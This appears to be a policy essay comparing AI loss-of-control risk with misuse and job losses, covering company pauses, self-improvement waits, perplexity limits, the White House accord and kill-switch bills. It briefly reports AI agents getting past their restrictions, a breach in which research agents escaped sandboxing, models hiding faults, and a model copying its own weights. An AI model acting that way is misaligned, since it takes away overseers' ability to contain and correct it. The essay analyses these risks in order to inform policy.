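The best reason to put loss of control first is that it may be irreversible. A company can rebuild a hacked network, and a government can support people who lose their jobs. But if an AI system has spread so far that nobody can remove it, people may be unable to repair the damage.

In OpenAI's 30 November post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, extend this worry to AI that works as intended. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They therefore want limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) may become, though these could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

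This is close to the passive loss of control described in the first section. thezvi discusses it as a "handover" in *AI #197*, saying that once superintelligence exists, strong pressures will push people to let it decide, and the known alternatives may look worse. Monitoring for disobedience would not catch this, because the AI would not be disobeying anyone.

The Free Press Journal reports that in September Altman named two ways AI could go catastrophically wrong: humanity losing control of the future to AI, and extraordinary power ending up in too few hands. He did not list job losses. Reducing the first risk could increase the second, because an authority strong enough to stop any company from losing control of its AI would hold a great deal of power.

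Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases the argument on the speed of AI progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay of 22 November. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when one upgraded model began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of results is conceivable "as soon as 2027" in research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of data. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

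Pachocki acknowledges that the comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because AI research relies more on experiments, which take time and computing power. But the timing matters even if governments aren't sure about 2027. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If legislation arrives two years late, a retraining law can still help people who have lost their jobs, but a law against runaway self-improvement may not help anyone.

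Competition is also part of the case, because a company that pauses bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

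According to thezvi in *AI #188*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, sees safety and alignment as engineering problems and expects AI companies to solve them, just as a chipmaker has to make chips that work. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. But customers put much less pressure on a company to fix faults that the model hides or that appear only inside the company's own research systems.

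### The case for putting present harms first

The harm recorded so far favours giving misuse and job losses higher priority than loss of control. Apollo's economists have estimated how much pay workers are already losing, and cybercrime is familiar enough that governments know roughly what their spending on cyber defence will achieve. There is no comparable record of catastrophes from loss of control.

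The lack of a past loss-of-control catastrophe is weak evidence of safety when models are changing quickly, because even a real danger would have caused no catastrophe before the first one. The same argument could be made about any imagined danger, so it gives governments a reason to investigate loss of control but not, by itself, a reason to rank it first.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view of AI behind many of these fears. They compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They favour policies that make society more resilient over those that restrict powerful AI to a few approved companies,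 partly because such restrictions concentrate power.

The Hugging Face breach partly supports this view. Two ordinary measures, better monitoring and tighter access, would probably have prevented it. But society's slow adoption of AI offered no protection, because the agents were running inside the company that built them. How quickly hospitals and banks adopt AI has little effect on what a developer's own research agents do in the near term.

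Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also emphasises ordinary engineering. "Very few people understand existing limitations of sandboxing," she wrote after the breach, according to Common Dreams. If she is right, a government could achieve a lot by enforcing basic standards for test environments without first deciding how likely a superintelligence is to escape.

Others would prioritise jobs. In *AI #170*, thezvi says the May 2026 papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* gives particular weight to good jobs and an end to war, and criticises it for not discussing existential risk. But not all labour economists think job losses are an emergency, as McCrory's disagreement with Amodei showed, so the argument from present harm is stronger for cyber misuse than for job losses.

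### Are the companies steering the rules?

The people who warn most loudly about loss of control also sell AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) notes that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off.

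President Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In September he asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt the leading companies and entrench them.

It is better to judge Amodei's proposals by their details than by his motives. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, reports that he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the new safety rules, and wants states to be free to set stricter ones. A company trying only to protect itself would be more likely to ask for the opposite. However, he also wants to block shipments of chips to China, cut off remote Chinese access to data centres and restrict distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Those restrictions might improve safety, but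 they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Lawmakers can be suspicious of them and still accept his proposals on liability and state rules.

### An expected-loss example

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its cost. The numbers here are invented, and they cover the next ten years:

- Serious cyber misuse has a 50 per cent chance of costing $500 billion, so the expected loss is $250 billion.
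- Mass job loss has a 40 per cent chance of costing $2 trillion, or $200 billion a year, so the expected loss is $800 billion.
- An irreversible loss of control would cost $1,000 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in eight or nine years. Its probability is the number people disagree about.

| Assumed probability of irreversible loss of control | Expected loss | Rank among the three |
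|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | Third |
| 1 in 2,000 | $500 billion | Second |
| 1 in 100 | $10 trillion | First |

On these assumptions, loss of control becomes a higher priority than misuse when its probability exceeds 1 in 4,000, and a higher priority than job losses when it exceeds 1 in 1,250. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 would therefore rank it above both, while someone who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 would rank it below both, even if they agree about everything else. Governments currently have no test that can show which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy.

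The ranking also leaves out how much a government can reduce each risk. If the same budget would remove 10 per cent of the expected harm from job losses but only 1 per cent of the risk from loss of control, the second break-even point rises tenfold, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 125. Someone who believes loss of control is the worse danger could therefore still favour spending the next million dollars on retraining.

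Irreversibility raises the cost of a harm because the losses never stop. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, a permanent loss of $1 trillion a year has a present value of $50 trillion, while the same loss for five years has a present value of less than $5 trillion.

Irreversibility also reduces the value of waiting for proof. If the job losses in the example happen and the government spends three years gathering evidence before introducing a perfect remedy, the remedy still prevents $1.4 trillion of the $2 trillion in harm. But if people permanently lose control of AI in the second year, a perfect remedy in the third prevents nothing. This is a good argument for cheap precautions against loss of control, such as monitoring and incident reports, even at a low assumed probability.

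The argument is weaker for precautions that would greatly slow AI development, because delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A long pause in AI development could lead to similar deaths if AI would have helped researchers find cures sooner.

### Shared remedies and real conflicts

Governments don't always have to choose between addressing misuse and loss of control, because some measures help with both. Strong security around a model's weights stops both a thief and a model trying to copy itself. Monitoring can catch an agent whether it is misaligned or working for a criminal. Incident reports are useful even before anyone knows which kind of agent was involved, since the victim of an intrusion usually can't tell at first whether a person ordered it.

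Anthropic says that delaying its next model helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Fixing such issues makes it harder for both people and AI systems to break in, so the same work helps guard against misuse and loss of control.

Fewer of these remedies would help with job losses. Reports on unreleased models could warn labour ministries as well as security agencies, and slower progress would give workers more time to adapt. But Altman and Brockman propose that the criteria for passing the first capability threshold focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. A model that is easy to monitor could still replace a company's accountants, so passing that test would not show how the model would affect employment.

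Work on one category of risk takes staff away from work on the others. InfoCom reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others. An engineer in that group who spends a month on filters for hacking requests can't spend that month testing models for deception. Government evaluators face the same choice with less money, and they may have only a few weeks with a model before its release.

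Legislative time is even scarcer. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a single 269-page draft bill with separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce and cybersecurity (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, quickly scrutinised a clause that would override state laws on AI development for three years. A dispute over one part of a combined bill can delay all the others.

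OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives a different reason for separating the subjects. It calls for special international oversight of superintelligence and warns that applying similar standards to much weaker systems would weaken that oversight. This argument makes sense for licences and inspections, but it is a poor reason to neglect workers, who need different help from different officials.

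### The pauses and proposed speed limits

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The September pause was mainly a response to loss of control, since its agents had been getting past their restrictions. When it paused in August, it was also concerned about Astra's hacking ability.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress was too slow. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. The training delay therefore addresses both misuse and loss of control, while the release pause mainly addresses misuse.

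Amodei calls the six-week concession "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and a pace of development tied to progress on safety. None of them is about employment. Amodei argues that the risks of misuse and loss of control both depend heavily on developers' choices, which is a fair reason to regulate developers on those two risks. Developers have much less influence over how employers use a model once it is on sale.

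The limit on self-improvement is the most specific proposal. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, so that people had time to study it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety research.

The length of the wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If each generation of models needed the previous one's help and training took almost no time, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow four. At today's pace, a 14-day wait mostly gives evaluators a head start, but it would not stop a fast feedback loop.

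Pachocki would instead set limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values being better. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems had about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a limit they won't cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought.

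A common limit would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to slow down. But as Pachocki himself notes, perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not improve when a model reasons step by step. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being almost three years apart, so a limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Pachocki also proposes using other measurements, but neither his essay nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing to the idea, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

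Some critics think pacing is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently, and that Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts. A ban would deal with irreversibility more directly than a waiting period, but its sponsors would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it. Their summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, which some existing models already do in parts of mathematics and programming.

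### What governments have done

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary agreement has four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

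The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the alignment of models. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is close to what happened in the Hugging Face breach. The accord therefore covers both loss of control and misuse, but none of its four layers deals with job losses. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." InfoCom reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its voluntary promises.

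The accord may also make it easier for companies to coordinate. thezvi describes it as a go-ahead for them to meet and agree on safety standards, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity limits under it. Amodei had said in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support.

The United States and China took a smaller step in September by agreeing to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Axios reported at the time that they had also agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue. A hotline could help with both misuse and loss of control. If an agent running in one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials could explain that nobody had ordered it, but this would help only if the other side believed them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes the difficult summer that preceded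 the dialogue.

Misuse still gets the most concrete measures. By late November the United States had a national policy for nucleic acid screening, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. This screening checks orders for synthetic DNA and RNA so that suppliers don't sell the ingredients of a biological weapon. In early December, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

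| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training pause | Partly, through security work | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's pause on general releases | Yes | Not mainly | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes | No |
| US–China incident hotline | Probably | Probably | No |
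| Nucleic acid screening and new encryption | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Partly | Yes | No |

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems. Obernolte and Trahan's Frontier Act, also from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could cover either misuse or loss of control.

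Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They will inherit several bills on keeping AI under control, but the workforce measures in the table exist only as one title of a draft bill. The new Congress could move those measures into a separate bill, so that help for displaced workers does not have to wait for agreement on superintelligence.
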